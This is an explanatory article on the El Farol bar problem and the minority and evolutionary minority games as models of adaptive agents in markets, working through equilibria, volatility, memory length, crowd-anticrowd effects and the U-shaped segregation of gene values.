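# The evolutionary minority game as a model of adaptive agents in markets

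## What it means to compete to be in the minority

A minority game is a repeated game in which an odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and the agents on the less crowded side win. The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang gave the game this form in 1997, and physicists and some economists have since used it as a very simple model of a financial market. In the evolutionary minority game, which Neil Johnson and colleagues introduced in 1999, agents that lose too much change how they play. Both games are of interest because the agents pursue only their own scores and cannot communicate, yet their choices sometimes produce more winners than random choice would, and sometimes far fewer.

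The problem is a little older than the game, and it started with a bar.

### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, based a puzzle for economists on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that used to have Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go without consulting one another. They know only how many people came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come, and not if more do.

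So each person needs a forecast of attendance. Suppose there were one correct way to make it, which any sensible person could work out. Then all hundred would arrive at the same number. If it were 30, everybody would go, and if it were 90, everybody would stay at home. Either way, the forecast would fail because people believed it. In a later note, *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur compares this to the Liar's Paradox.

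Arthur challenged economists' usual assumption that people reason deductively, deriving conclusions from well-defined premises. Deduction works for noughts and crosses, where a player can find the perfect move. But it needs premises about what the other players will do, and nobody in the bar problem has any. According to Arthur, people reason inductively instead. They look for patterns, form a few rough hypotheses, act on the one that has worked best lately and drop it when it has failed often enough. Chess players do this when they guess at an opponent's plan.

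Arthur simulated a crowd of 100 such people. He wrote several dozen types of predictor, which are rules for forecasting next week's attendance from past attendance, and gave each agent a random set of them (6, 12 or 23, say). If the last five weeks brought 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35 people, the rule "same as last week" gives 35, "same as two weeks ago" gives 22, "same as five weeks ago" gives 76, and "last week's number mirrored around 50" gives 65. An agent goes out if it acts on either of the first two rules and stays in if it acts on either of the others. Each agent acts on whichever of its predictors has been most accurate so far. Once the actual attendance is known, the agent updates the accuracy record of all its predictors, including the ones it did not use, so it can return to a predictor it had stopped using.

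Average attendance settled at 60 in every experiment. About 40% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60% forecast fewer, although individual agents never stopped switching predictors. Regular cycles disappeared quickly, because once several agents used a three-week cycle to predict a crowd, they stayed at home and broke the cycle. Arthur explained the average of 60 by feedback. If 70% of the active predictors forecast a crowd for a long time, only about 30 people would come, agents would switch to predictors with low forecasts because these had proved accurate, and attendance would recover. He admitted that making this argument exact was not easy. Zambrano (2004) later treated the bar as a formal game, worked out its equilibria in randomised choices, and analysed mathematically how the agents' inductive method leads to behaviour resembling those equilibria.

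That last result points to an exception to the paradox. A shared forecast cannot be right if it sends everyone the same way, but if each person goes with a probability of roughly 0.6, everyone can expect about 60 people and be about right. The simulation also depends on variety in the predictors. Arthur noted that if every available predictor always gave a number below 60, all 100 agents would turn up every week.

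### One round of the minority game

A bar that draws 20 people one week and 100 the next has the right average attendance, 60, but pleases almost nobody. Three years after Arthur's paper, Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified the problem so that the average was no longer interesting and only the swings were left to study.

Challet and Zhang made the two options alike in the minority game. In the El Farol bar game, staying at home is often modelled as a safe choice. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), for instance, gives a person at home zero points whatever happens at the bar. The minority game has no safe choice. Each of N agents picks one of two sides, and the side with fewer agents wins. N is odd to prevent ties. After each round,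 the agents learn which side won but not by how much. Challet and Zhang gave each winner a point and each loser nothing. Many later versions, and the arithmetic below, give winners +1 and losers -1, which leaves the agents' aims unchanged.

If we label the two sides +1 and -1, the sum of all the choices is the imbalance A, the number of agents on the first side minus the number on the second. With 101 agents, a split of 48 against 53 gives an imbalance of size 5. Losers always outnumber winners, so the points in any round add up to minus the size of the imbalance. The best the group can do is lose one point in total, when 50 agents win and 51 lose. When only one agent wins and 100 lose, 49 winning places go unfilled.

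To work out what rational agents should do in a single round, game theorists look for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. A split of 50 against 51 is an equilibrium. A winner who switches joins the larger side and loses. A loser who switches brings the other side to 51, which makes it the majority, and so loses again. No other split is stable. At 48 against 53, for example, a loser who switches makes the split 49 against 52 and wins.

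Kets (2007) points out in *The minority game* that the stability is weak, since a loser who switches sides is neither better nor worse off. There are also about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> equilibria of this sort, because any 50 of the 101 agents can be the winners, on either side.

In another equilibrium, every agent tosses a fair coin. If the other 100 agents are all tossing coins, each side is equally likely to end up in the minority, so an agent can do no better than toss a coin too. This is the only equilibrium in which all the agents follow the same strategy. If they all chose the left side with probability 0.6, the left would usually be crowded, and any one of them would do better by always going right. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, found all the equilibria for every odd number of players, including some in which only some of the agents toss coins.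 For example, with 20 agents fixed on each side and the remaining 61 tossing coins, no agent has a reason to change.

### Why the agents cannot simply pick an equilibrium

An agent who has worked out that 50 of the 101 agents should go left and 51 right still does not know which group it belongs to. The possible even splits differ only in which agents win, so none is better for everybody and none stands out as the one to aim for. Over many rounds the agents could take turns, and each would then win almost half the time, but they have no way to agree on a rota.

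The coin toss is different because agents could arrive at it by reasoning from symmetry alone. But Kets sees an incentive to study the past, since if some of the others are not quite random, an agent who spots the pattern can do better than by tossing a coin. Once many agents do this, they are back in Arthur's bar, where their forecasts about each other change the behavior they are trying to forecast.

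The outcome of repeated play depends largely on how the agents learn. Kets and Voorneveld compared several standard learning processes from economics. In one, agents choose a best reply to something the others have done recently and, when two replies look equally good, stay with the one they used last. If they remember at least two rounds, these agents end up in one of the even splits. In another, agents choose with a little random error. The equilibria that survive as the error shrinks to zero include the coin toss, at least in the three-player game that Kets and Voorneveld solved. The rules of the game alone therefore do not determine how a crowd will behave, which is a good reason to be careful with any claim that "the minority game predicts" something.

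### The coin-toss benchmark

Agents who choose by tossing coins use no information and learn nothing, so they are a natural baseline. If adaptive agents outperform the coin-tossers, adaptation has helped the group.

The comparison uses two measures, volatility and efficiency. Volatility is the average of A squared over many rounds, divided by N. Efficiency is the number of winners divided by the largest possible number, (N - 1)/2. For agents who choose by tossing a coin, volatility is exactly 1, whatever the size of the group. Squaring A gives N terms in which an agent's choice is multiplied by itself, each equal to 1, plus cross terms between different agents, which average out to zero when the agents choose independently. Volatility above 1 means that agents tend to choose the same side, and volatility below 1 means that, on balance, they tend to choose opposite sides.

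If 101 agents each choose a side by tossing a coin, the two sides differ by about 8 agents on average. A typical round therefore has 46 or 47 winners out of a possible 50, an efficiency of 93%. The average agent loses about 0.08 points per round (8/101).

| 101 agents, every round | Average gap | Winners | Efficiency | Volatility | Points per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 against 51 | 1 | 50 | 100% | 0.01 | -0.01 |
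| Everyone tosses a coin | 8 | 46.5 | 93% | 1 | -0.08 |
| 1 against 100 | 99 | 1 | 2% | 97 | -0.98 |

Considering one agent separately from the 100 others also gives the figure of 0.08 and shows where the loss comes from. If the others split unevenly, the agent's choice cannot change which side is smaller, so a coin toss wins half the time and the average payoff is zero. If the others split 50 to 50, whichever side the agent joins becomes the majority, and the agent loses. The chance of such a tie among 100 coin-tossers is 0.0796, which accounts for the entire average loss. Self-impact is this report's term for the effect of an agent's own choice on which side is in the minority (many papers call it market impact).

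Self-impact is larger in small groups, where exact ties are more common. For 11 agents, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.25 a round. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 copies of a small language model play the game. The copies lost 0.26 a round with a volatility of 1.00, so as a group they did about as well as agents choosing by coin flip.

Volatility usually rises as efficiency falls, and Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, describe it as an inverse measure of efficiency, but the two measures are not interchangeable. If 101 agents split 50 to 51 in nine rounds out of ten, and all but one choose the same side in the tenth, their volatility is nearly 10, compared with 1 for agents who toss coins. Yet their efficiency is 90%, only slightly below that of the coin-tossers. Volatility squares the difference between the two sides, so rare, very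 uneven splits count heavily. That may be appropriate in a model of market crashes, but it is less obviously right for measuring how many agents end up in the minority.

### Buyers and sellers

The game becomes a model of a market if the two sides are buying and selling. The minority does well because the price is high when buyers outnumber sellers and low when sellers outnumber buyers. A is then the excess demand that pushes the price up or down. Challet, Marsili and Zhang, in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, argue that the game captures something practitioners know well, which is that traders compete for a small residual advantage that vanishes if too many of them pursue it. The bar problem can also be read as a market. In the version given in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, 60 units of an asset are on sale each day, every unit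 pays its owner one euro that evening, and each person either spends one euro or keeps it. The price is the number of buyers divided by 60, so buying is profitable when fewer than 60 people buy.

Some writers dispute the resemblance. *Instability and Information* (2015) repeats the story about high and low prices and then asks, "High or low with respect to what?" In the bar market, the price can be compared with the asset's fixed payout of one euro, but an ordinary share has no fixed payout, and its buyer hopes to sell it later for more. In *Physicists attempt to scale the ivory towers of finance* (1999), Farmer, who had co-founded a trading firm, calls the connection "only metaphorical" because the game has no prices and traders profit by anticipating the majority, for instance by buying before everyone else does. The objection is serious, and it motivated a rival model, the dollar game.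 But it does not apply to the minority game as a model of crowded roads or bars, where being in the minority is itself the reward.

### Two meanings of "evolutionary"

Writers in this literature use the word "evolutionary" for two different processes, which causes some confusion. One is the replacement of bad players. In their 1997 paper, Challet and Zhang from time to time replaced the worst player with a clone of the best, which had the same rules of play but scores reset to zero. When they let one of the clone's rules change at random, the swings in attendance shrank over time. Without these changes, the population filled up with copies of a single player and the waste was tremendous. Kets and Voorneveld study a mathematical relative of this process, the replicator dynamic, in which players who score above the average leave more offspring and each offspring inherits its parent's choice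 of side.

The other process is self-revision, in which the players stay and their behaviour changes. Arthur called his bar model evolutionary, or more exactly co-evolutionary, because the success of each hypothesis depended on the hypotheses other people were using, although the same 100 people stayed in the model throughout. The evolutionary minority game of 1999 also uses self-revision. Each agent has a single number, its probability of doing what past outcomes suggest, and an agent that has lost too much draws a new number within a set distance of the old one. It does not copy a more successful agent, and it stays in the game however badly it does.

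## The 1997 minority game: agents with fixed tables of rules

Arthur made up the forecasting rules for his bar model himself, so a different list of rules might have produced a different crowd. Challet and Zhang avoided this problem by letting a rule depend only on the last m winning sides. A complete rule is then a list of which side to choose after each possible history, and the possible rules are easy to count.

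Physicists call such a list a strategy, but it is really a look-up table. Call the two sides L and R, and let the agents remember two rounds. There are four possible histories (written here with the older result first), and one possible table is this:

| Last two winning sides | Choose |
|---|---|
| L, L | R |
| L, R | L |
| R, L | L |
| R, R | R |

Reading down the right-hand column gives the table a short name, RLLR. Each of the four entries can be L or R, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 tables. An agent using the table LLLL goes left whatever the history. With a memory of m rounds there are 2<sup>m</sup> histories and 2 to the power 2<sup>m</sup> tables, or 256 tables for m = 3 and about 4.3 billion for m = 5.

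At the start of the game each agent draws a few tables at random, usually two, and keeps them to the end. After every round it gives a virtual point to each of its tables that predicted the winning side, including any it did not use. In the next round it plays the table with the most virtual points, tossing a coin to break ties. The agent wins a real point only if the table it played was right. Arthur's agents kept score of their predictors in much the same way.

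### Four rounds by hand

Suppose five agents with a memory of two rounds have drawn the tables below, and that right won the two rounds before the game began. Winning choices are in bold.

| Agent | First table | Second table | Round 1 (after RR) | Round 2 (after RR) | Round 3 (after RL) | Round 4 (after LL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RLLR | LLRL | **R** | R | **L** | R |
| 2 | LLRR | RRLR | **R** | R | R | R |
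| 3 | RRRL | RLRR | L | R | R | R |
| 4 | LRLL | LLLR | L | R | **L** | **L** |
| 5 | LLLL | LRRL | L | **L** | R | **L** |

In round 1 the history is RR, so only the last letter of each table matters. No table has any points yet, so the agents choose between their tables by tossing coins. Suppose all five draw their first table. Agents 1 and 2 go right, the other three go left, and right wins. Every table ending in R now gets a virtual point, including the second tables of agents 3 and 4, which nobody played.

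Right has again won the last two rounds, so the agents face the same history in round 2. Agents 3 and 4 switch to their second tables, which are now a point ahead, and go right. Agents 1 and 2 go right as before. Agent 5, whose tables both end in L, is alone on the left and wins. Every table ending in L gains a point, so all ten tables now have one point each.

The history in round 3 is RL, so the third letter of each table gives the choice. The agents toss coins again to choose between their tables. Suppose agents 1 and 2 get their first table and agent 5 gets its second; agents 3 and 4 would make the same choice with either table. Agents 1 and 4 choose left and win. In round 4, the history is LL, agent 2 switches to its second table, and agent 5 returns to its first. Left wins again, chosen by agents 4 and 5.

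Agents 1, 4 and 5 now have two real points each, agent 2 has one and agent 3 has none. Each of agent 3's tables has been right once, but both times the agent was playing the other table.

Challet and Zhang saw something similar with 1,001 players. The gap between the best and worst players grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds played, while the average virtual gains of the tables converged. No table is better than another in the long run, because the rules are the same for both sides. Challet and Zhang attributed the bad results to unlucky combinations of tables, used at the wrong moments. Players who often switched tables also tended to win less.

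### Volatility and the length of memory

A large crowd with a short memory constantly produces lopsided rounds like round 2, where four agents chose one side and one chose the other. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated 101 agents with two tables each, using 32 runs of 10,000 rounds for each memory length. When memories were short, the agents did much worse than coin-tossers, and the results varied considerably from one deal of the tables to the next. As memory grew, volatility fell to its lowest point at m = 6, well below the coin-toss value of 1, and then rose slowly back towards 1.

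They repeated this with crowds of between 11 and 1,001 agents. When they plotted volatility against the ratio 2<sup>m</sup>/N, the number of histories per agent, the results fell on nearly the same curve whatever the size of the crowd. At the low end of the curve volatility is inversely proportional to the ratio, so if memory stays short and the crowd doubles, volatility doubles too. (For coin-tossers it would stay at 1.)

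Savit and colleagues estimated from these simulations that the curve is lowest at a ratio of about 0.5. A later exact calculation, described below, gives a critical value of 0.3374 for agents with two tables. For 101 agents, that means about 34 histories, or a memory of 5.1 rounds. Memory has to be a whole number, so the nearest choices are m = 5, which gives a ratio of 0.32, and m = 6, which gives 0.63. For 1,001 agents, the critical memory is 8.4 rounds. If the number of agents doubles, adding one round of memory keeps the ratio the same.

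Challet and Zhang had already tried memories of 6, 8 and 10 rounds with their 1,001 players. They found that the swings shrank as memory increased, and concluded that players with larger "brains" cope better with each other. The full curve shows that this holds only up to a certain memory length.

Savit and colleagues also checked whether the record of past winners helped to predict the next one. With 101 agents and m = 4, each side won half the time after every four-round history, so an agent with a memory of four rounds or fewer could not predict the winner better than chance. Five-round histories did contain some information about the next winner, but the agents remembered only four rounds. From m = 6 upwards, the agents' histories did help to predict the winner, and some agents won more than half of their rounds.

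Savit and colleagues call the short-memory game an efficient market, in the economists' sense that the traders have competed away all the information they can use. Efficiency can also mean how many agents win, and by that measure the game can do badly. With very short memories, no agent can predict the winning side from the history it sees, and very few agents win. This is a reason to doubt that unpredictable prices show a market is working well for the people in it.

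### Crowds and anticrowds

Savit and colleagues explain why short memories do so much harm by following a single history through the game. The first time it appears, the agents split more or less at random. If right wins, every table that lists right for that history gains a point, and the next time the history appears, any agent that holds such a table tends to use it. Only agents whose two tables both list left will go left, which is about a quarter of them (½ × ½), so three-quarters go right and lose. The tables that list left then catch up, and the third time the history appears, the agents again split more or less at random. Rounds 1 and 2 of the example followed exactly this pattern.

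Johnson, Hart and Hui found an explanation for the whole curve in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*. Agents playing the same table always make the same choice, so they form a crowd. Agents playing the opposite table, such as RRLL against LLRR, always make the opposite choice and form the anticrowd. If 20 agents play a table and 15 play its opposite, the 15 cancel out 15 of the 20, leaving only five to shift the total. Volatility is high when big crowds have little or no anticrowd.

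One can do this calculation by hand for short memories. Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, reduce the 16 tables for m = 2 to eight: LLLL, RRLL, RLRL, LRRL and their four opposites. Any two of the eight either are opposites or agree on exactly half of the histories, in which case their effects are unrelated on average. Simulations that use only these eight tables give almost the same volatility as simulations with all 16.

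An agent plays whichever of its two tables has the higher virtual score, so it plays the top-ranked of the eight tables if either draw produced it. The probability of this is 1 - (7/8)<sup>2</sup>, or 15/64, which is about 24 of the 101 agents. An agent plays the bottom table only if it drew that table twice, which has a probability of 1/64, so one or two agents do. A table gains a point exactly when its opposite does not, so the top and bottom tables are opposites, as are the second from the top and the second from the bottom, and so on. Agents playing opposite tables cancel each other out, leaving net crowds of 22.1, 15.8, 9.5 and 3.2 agents in the four pairs. The sum of the squares of these numbers, divided by 101, gives a volatility of 8.3. A typical round would have roughly 36 agents on one side and 65 on the other.

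The general formula for short memories and two tables is N/(3 × 2<sup>m</sup>), multiplied by a factor very close to 1. Savit and colleagues had found the same inverse dependence on the ratio in their simulations. Simulated values tend to be somewhat lower than those from the formula because the formula omits ties between tables.

With longer memories there are many more tables to draw from, and fewer agents hold one of the leading ones. Some agents have drawn two bad tables and must play one of them, so anticrowds appear. In Hart and Johnson's simulations, the opposite of the most popular table was the least popular at m = 2. At m = 5 it was one of the most popular, and crowd and anticrowd largely cancelled. At m = 10 hardly any two agents play the same table or exactly opposite ones, and they behave almost like independent coin-tossers. An approximate formula for long memories, 1 - N/2<sup>m+1</sup>,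 gives a volatility of 0.95 for 101 agents at m = 10.

The good results in the middle therefore depend on some agents being stuck with bad tables. If each agent has four or six tables instead of two, most agents can avoid using a bad one, so the anticrowds shrink and the dip in the curve becomes shallower. Challet and Zhang had noticed that players did worse on average when given more tables, from two up to nine, and suggested that players with many tables switch too often and get "confused". Both confusion and crowding may play a part, but crowding seems to me the better explanation, because agents with more tables are all more likely to hold one of the current favourites.

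### What the agents minimise

In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina solved the game with mathematics that physicists had developed for spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms interact in random and conflicting ways. In the game, the randomness comes from how the tables are assigned to agents. To make the problem solvable, they drew the history in each round at random, made tables gain or lose points in proportion to the size of the imbalance, and assumed a very large number of agents, with a fixed ratio of histories to agents.

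A table's score depends on how it does across all the histories, so an agent's habits change slowly, over many repetitions of each history. Challet and colleagues showed that over these long periods the agents' adaptation steadily lowers a quantity they call H, which measures how predictable the game is. H is the average, over all the histories, of the square of the average imbalance after each one. If neither side is more crowded on average after LR, that history adds nothing. If the right side has on average six more agents than the left, it adds 36, and an agent with a table that goes left after LR gains by using that table more. Doing so also makes the right side less crowded. The agents therefore reduce H by exploiting whatever patterns their tables allow.

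In this version of the game, the agents' total losses equal the average of A squared, which is volatility multiplied by N. Suppose that after some history the imbalance is 50 agents to the right one time and 50 to the left the next. The average imbalance is zero, so the history adds nothing to H, but the losses are large. This happens when the agents' memories are short.

Above the critical ratio of 0.3374, the agents cannot reduce H to zero. H has a single minimum, and Yeung and Zhang explain that the agents end up in the same state whatever scores they started with. Many are frozen, meaning that one of their tables stays ahead for good and they never switch again. According to *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, frozen agents earn more on average than the others. Below the critical ratio, H is zero and no agent is frozen. Many states have H = 0, and the initial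 scores determine which one the agents reach.

By a rough count, the transition happens when there are just enough switching agents to cancel every pattern. Removing all the patterns means meeting one condition for each history, and each agent that still switches can adjust only how often it plays its first table. The formulas of Challet and colleagues imply that about two-thirds of the agents are frozen just above the critical point. The share that still switches is 0.3374, which is also the ratio of histories to agents, so there is one switching agent for each history. Volatility at that point is about 0.11.

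Hart and Johnson argue that "phase transition" is not strictly the right name, because volatility never drops to zero at any finite memory length. This objection is partly a matter of definition, since the abrupt change is in H and in the number of frozen agents, and it is only abrupt in an infinitely large crowd. Their stronger objection is that theories of this kind do not reproduce the simulations over the full range of memory lengths. Below the critical point, H is zero whether the swings are large or small, so it cannot explain their size. Challet and colleagues acknowledge that the back-and-forth motion in this region needs a more careful treatment than they gave it.

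Zhu and Meng (2026), in *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs*, extend the calculation to a game where each agent plays in several small, overlapping groups at once and uses the same table in all of them. In their approximation, the critical ratio rises with the number of groups an agent belongs to and falls as the groups get larger.

### Agents that allow for self-impact

The virtual scores are flawed because they ignore how an agent's own choice affects the outcome, as round 1 of the example shows. Right won because only two of the five agents chose it, and agent 3 gave its unused second table a point for naming right. But if agent 3 had played that table, three agents would have chosen right, and right would have lost. Zhu and Meng call this way of scoring price-taking, after the economists' term for traders who assume that their own orders do not move the price.

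Challet and colleagues worked out that if the agents give each table the score it would really have earned, adaptation lowers total losses instead of H. The agents settle into a Nash equilibrium in which each plays a single table permanently, and volatility is much lower than with the usual scores. The correction to any one score is small, and becomes relatively smaller as the number of agents grows, but it does not average out over the histories. Below the critical point, even a tiny bonus for the table in use cuts volatility substantially.

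In the five-agent example, correct scores would have given agents 3 and 4 no reason to switch after round 1, because they would have lost on either side. With a small bonus for the table in use, both stay on the left. Right wins again, the history is still RR, and every later round is the same. Each round has two winners, the maximum possible, but they are always agents 1 and 2. Challet and colleagues found similar locking in large crowds. When the agents used real histories and allowed for self-impact, the game fell into a repeating cycle that visited only a few of the possible histories, and volatility shrank towards zero as the crowd grew.

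Real traders might not be able to score an unused table correctly. To do so, an agent has to know what it would have earned by playing the table, but under the 1997 rules it learns only which side won, not how close the result was. Challet and colleagues suggest the bonus as a workaround for agents who cannot separate their own effect from everyone else's.

### Random histories

The agents in this game use past outcomes to choose a side, much like traders who study past prices for patterns. Cavagna, in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, tested whether the game's volatility depends on the real history. In every round he gave all the agents the same random history in place of the real one. They looked it up in their tables, chose a side, and updated their scores according to which side actually won. With 101 agents, the volatility curve was the same as with the real history, including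 the dip below the coin-toss value.

When Cavagna gave each agent a different random history, the dip disappeared and the agents did no better or worse than coin-tossers. The agents need to respond to the same signal, even if that signal is false. The crowd explanation accounts for this, since two agents with opposite tables cancel out only if they both use the same row. Cavagna concluded that the model has no room for forecasting the future from an understanding of the past.

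He also wrote that the main features of the game were "completely independent" of memory, which turned out to be too strong. In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili found that above the critical ratio, volatility is lower with real histories than with random ones. In that range, one side is more likely to win after some histories than after others, so real histories do not all come up equally often. The agents in effect face fewer histories, which lowers the ratio of histories to agents and brings the game closer to the point where volatility is lowest.

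Challet and Marsili agreed with Cavagna that using real histories made no difference to volatility below the critical ratio. But Ho, Man and colleagues found a difference there as well in *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game*, which used much larger simulations, with up to 3,232 players and 1,000 runs for each setting. When the ratio was below about 0.2, volatility was higher with real histories than with random ones. This difference grew with the number of players, and with only 101 players the variation between runs had hidden it.

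Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the tables' scores resetting. With real histories and a short memory, each history tends to come up twice in every 2<sup>m+1</sup> rounds, once with each side winning. The scores are then level again, as all ten were after round 2 of the example. Random histories do not follow this pattern, so some tables build up larger leads. Players stick with those tables for longer, which makes the crowd slightly less likely to move all at once.

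*Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories*, by Coolen, develops an exact theory of the game with real histories. Coolen's approximate solution of this theory gives the same critical point as random histories do. He also lists variants in which real and random histories give clearly different results, such as games where the agents have memories of different lengths. In the standard game, real histories change the size of the swings but not the general shape of the curve. The agents can beat coin-tossers without knowing anything about the past, so their success is poor evidence that real traders gain by studying old prices.

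### Replacing the worst player

These results are all for a fixed set of players. Challet and Zhang ran experiments with selection, in which clones of the best player replaced the worst. The swings shrank only if the clones' tables could change at random, and even then they levelled off short of the ideal. Exact clones hold identical tables and differ only in their virtual scores, so a population of them has almost no players who could form an anticrowd.

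In another experiment, all the players began with a memory of two rounds, and a clone could occasionally gain or lose a round of memory. Gains were no more likely than losses, but average memory still rose before levelling off, at a higher value for 1,001 players than for 101. Challet and Zhang call this an arms race. In a mixed population, players with longer memories had won more points than those with shorter ones, at least up to about six rounds, so the best player at any moment was likely to have a longer memory than most.

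Savit and colleagues left selection out of their version of the game, so they called it adaptive but not evolutionary. They suspected that some kinds of evolution would move a crowd from short memories and large swings towards the best point on the curve. The 1997 experiments are consistent with that, but the memory length the crowd settled at also depended on how often Challet and Zhang replaced a player, so it was not simply the best length for a crowd of that size.

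Selection brings in new tables only by removing a whole agent, and an agent that survives never learns anything beyond its own tables. Hart and Johnson point out that without selection, a table nobody drew at the start can never appear in that run. With a memory of eight rounds there are about 10<sup>77</sup> tables, and 101 agents with two each hold at most 202 of them. However often agent 3 in the example loses, it can only switch between RRRL and RLRR, and it cannot decide to do the opposite of their entries.

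## The 1999 evolutionary game: agents that change how often they follow the past

The evolutionary game in *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* (Johnson, Hui and colleagues, 1999) replaces the agents' private tables with a single forecast that they all share. Over time, an agent that keeps losing can go from always following the forecast to always doing the opposite.

### The rules

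The forecast comes from a table that all the agents share. For each possible history, the table holds the side that won the last time this history occurred. With a memory of two rounds it might look like this:

| Last two winning sides | Side that won next, last time |
|---|---|
| L, L | R |
| L, R | R |
| R, L | L |
| R, R | L |

Suppose right won two rounds ago and left won the last round. The table gives left as the predictor for the coming round. If right then wins, the third entry changes from L to R, the history becomes L, R, and right becomes the next predictor.

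If all the agents followed the predictor, they would all choose the same side and lose. So each agent has a gene value p between 0 and 1. It follows the predictor with probability p and does the opposite with probability 1 - p. In the example, an agent with p = 0.8 goes left four times out of five. An agent with p = 1 always follows the predictor, an agent with p = 0 always opposes it, and an agent with p = 0.5 is equally likely to do either.

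The agents start with random gene values and a score of zero. Each round has five steps:

1. The agents look up the predictor for the present history.
2. Each agent follows it with probability p and otherwise takes the other side.
3. Agents on the smaller side gain a point, and the others lose a point.
4. An agent whose score has fallen below the threshold d draws a new gene value and starts again from a score of zero.
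5. The winning side goes into the shared table, and the history moves on by one round.

The usual threshold is -4. Taken literally, this means an agent changes its gene value only when its score reaches -5, but the published formulas and the figures below use four lost points. The agent draws its new value uniformly from a range of width 0.2 centred on the old one, so the mutation step is 0.1. The boundaries at 0 and 1 are reflecting. For example, an agent at 0.05 draws from between -0.05 and 0.15, and a draw of -0.03 becomes 0.03.

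An agent has no information about which gene values do well, and it is equally likely to move in either direction. Johnson and colleagues admitted that this is a crude way to learn but thought it fairly close to what people do, though they offered only their own experience as support. The rule is still in use. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) uses the same number p to set how far small language models follow or oppose their own forecasts.

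### The population splits

Johnson and colleagues considered two outcomes plausible before they ran the game. Because the agents all want to differ from one another, their gene values might spread evenly between 0 and 1. Or, because no gene value is best in advance, the agents might become indifferent to the predictor and their gene values might cluster around one half.

In simulations with 101 agents and a memory of three rounds, the gene values clustered near 0 and 1, forming a U-shaped distribution. This pattern, called segregation, appeared whatever gene values the agents started with. The lifespan L(p), the average number of rounds an agent keeps gene value p, was also longest at the two ends and shortest in the middle.

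Hui, Lo and Johnson (1999) stress in *Segregation in a competing and evolving population* that individual agents keep changing their gene values after the U-shaped distribution of those values has stopped changing.

Hui and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time: memories of one to eight rounds, thresholds from -1 to -9, crowds of 11 to 81 agents, and mutation ranges up to a width of 2, at which the new gene value is independent of the old one. The distribution kept its shape throughout. Lifespans grew in proportion to the size of the threshold and were longer in larger crowds. The two papers do not quite agree on the mutation range. Johnson and colleagues had found the longest lifespans and the widest separation of gene values at a width of about 0.5. This effect, if real, is probably small.

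Segregation helped the group. According to Johnson and colleagues, the number of agents on each side fluctuated less than it would if everyone tossed coins, and agents lasted about twice as long on average. The lifespan comparison slightly overstates the benefit. It assumes that N coin-tossers together lose √N points a round, which is about 10 points for 101 agents and gives an average lifespan of 40 rounds. But √N is the root-mean-square gap between the two sides. The average gap is about 8, so coin-tossers would last about 50 rounds. The adaptive agents' average of about 80 rounds is 1.6 times as long.

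### Why the history makes no difference

The length of the memory has no effect because all the agents receive the same predictor. In each round, some agents follow the predictor, the rest oppose it, and the smaller group wins. Suppose the predictor is left and 48 of the 101 agents follow it and win. If the predictor were right instead of left, the same 48 agents would go right and still win. The predicted side therefore does not affect agents' points, which depend only on who follows the predictor and who opposes it. It does not affect gene values either, because they change only when agents lose points.

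The choice of shared predictor therefore doesn't matter. Johnson and colleagues tried a table that never changed and a table chosen at random in every round, and the distribution and the lifespans stayed essentially the same. Burgos and Ceva (2000), in *Self organization in a minority game*, removed the history. Their agents chose side 1 with probability p and side 0 with probability 1 - p. Over 10,000 runs of 100,000 rounds each, the distribution of gene values was indistinguishable from that of the original game.

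Challet and Marsili showed that in the 1997 game, by contrast, real histories do affect the size of the swings. Each agent in that game has its own tables, so a different history divides the agents differently.

Burgos and Ceva contrast their result with Cavagna's, in which agents had to receive the same information, true or false, to coordinate. The contrast is smaller than it appears, because agents without memory still agree on which side is side 1, so a gene value of 0.9 means "usually choose side 1" for all of them. If each agent received its own private random predictor, even the choices of an agent that always followed it would look random to the others, and gene values would have no effect.

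An agent with p = 1 looks like a trader who expects past patterns to repeat. Johnson and colleagues wrote that a successful trader follows a trend while it lasts and correctly predicts when it will end. No agent in the game can do that. An agent with p = 0.7, for example, departs from the predictor at random moments, and it would do equally well if the predictor were meaningless. Extreme agents do better because they are consistent, so their advantage doesn't show whether following trends is profitable. In the version without memory, the extreme agents would be traders who buy in every round or sell in every round for as long as they keep their gene values, which no real trader has the money or the shares to do.

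### Three agents

The advantage of consistency is easiest to see with three agents whose gene values p are 0, ½ and 1. The agent with p = 1 follows the predictor and the agent with p = 0 opposes it, so they are always on opposite sides. The agent with p = ½ joins one side at random and puts it in the majority, so it loses every round, while each of the other two wins half the time.

The extreme agents average 0 points per round, and the cautious agent averages -1. Their total of -1 is the best three agents can do, since at most one can win each round. Three cautious agents do worse. Each wins only if the other two choose the same side and it chooses the opposite side, which has a probability of ¼. Each therefore averages -0.5 points per round, for a total of -1.5.

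With a threshold of -4, the cautious agent needs a new gene value after four rounds. Its value drifts towards 0 or 1 but cannot settle there. If it ends up near 1, two agents have values near 1 and almost always choose the same side. Both lose, the agent near 0 wins, and one of the losers soon has to change its value again.

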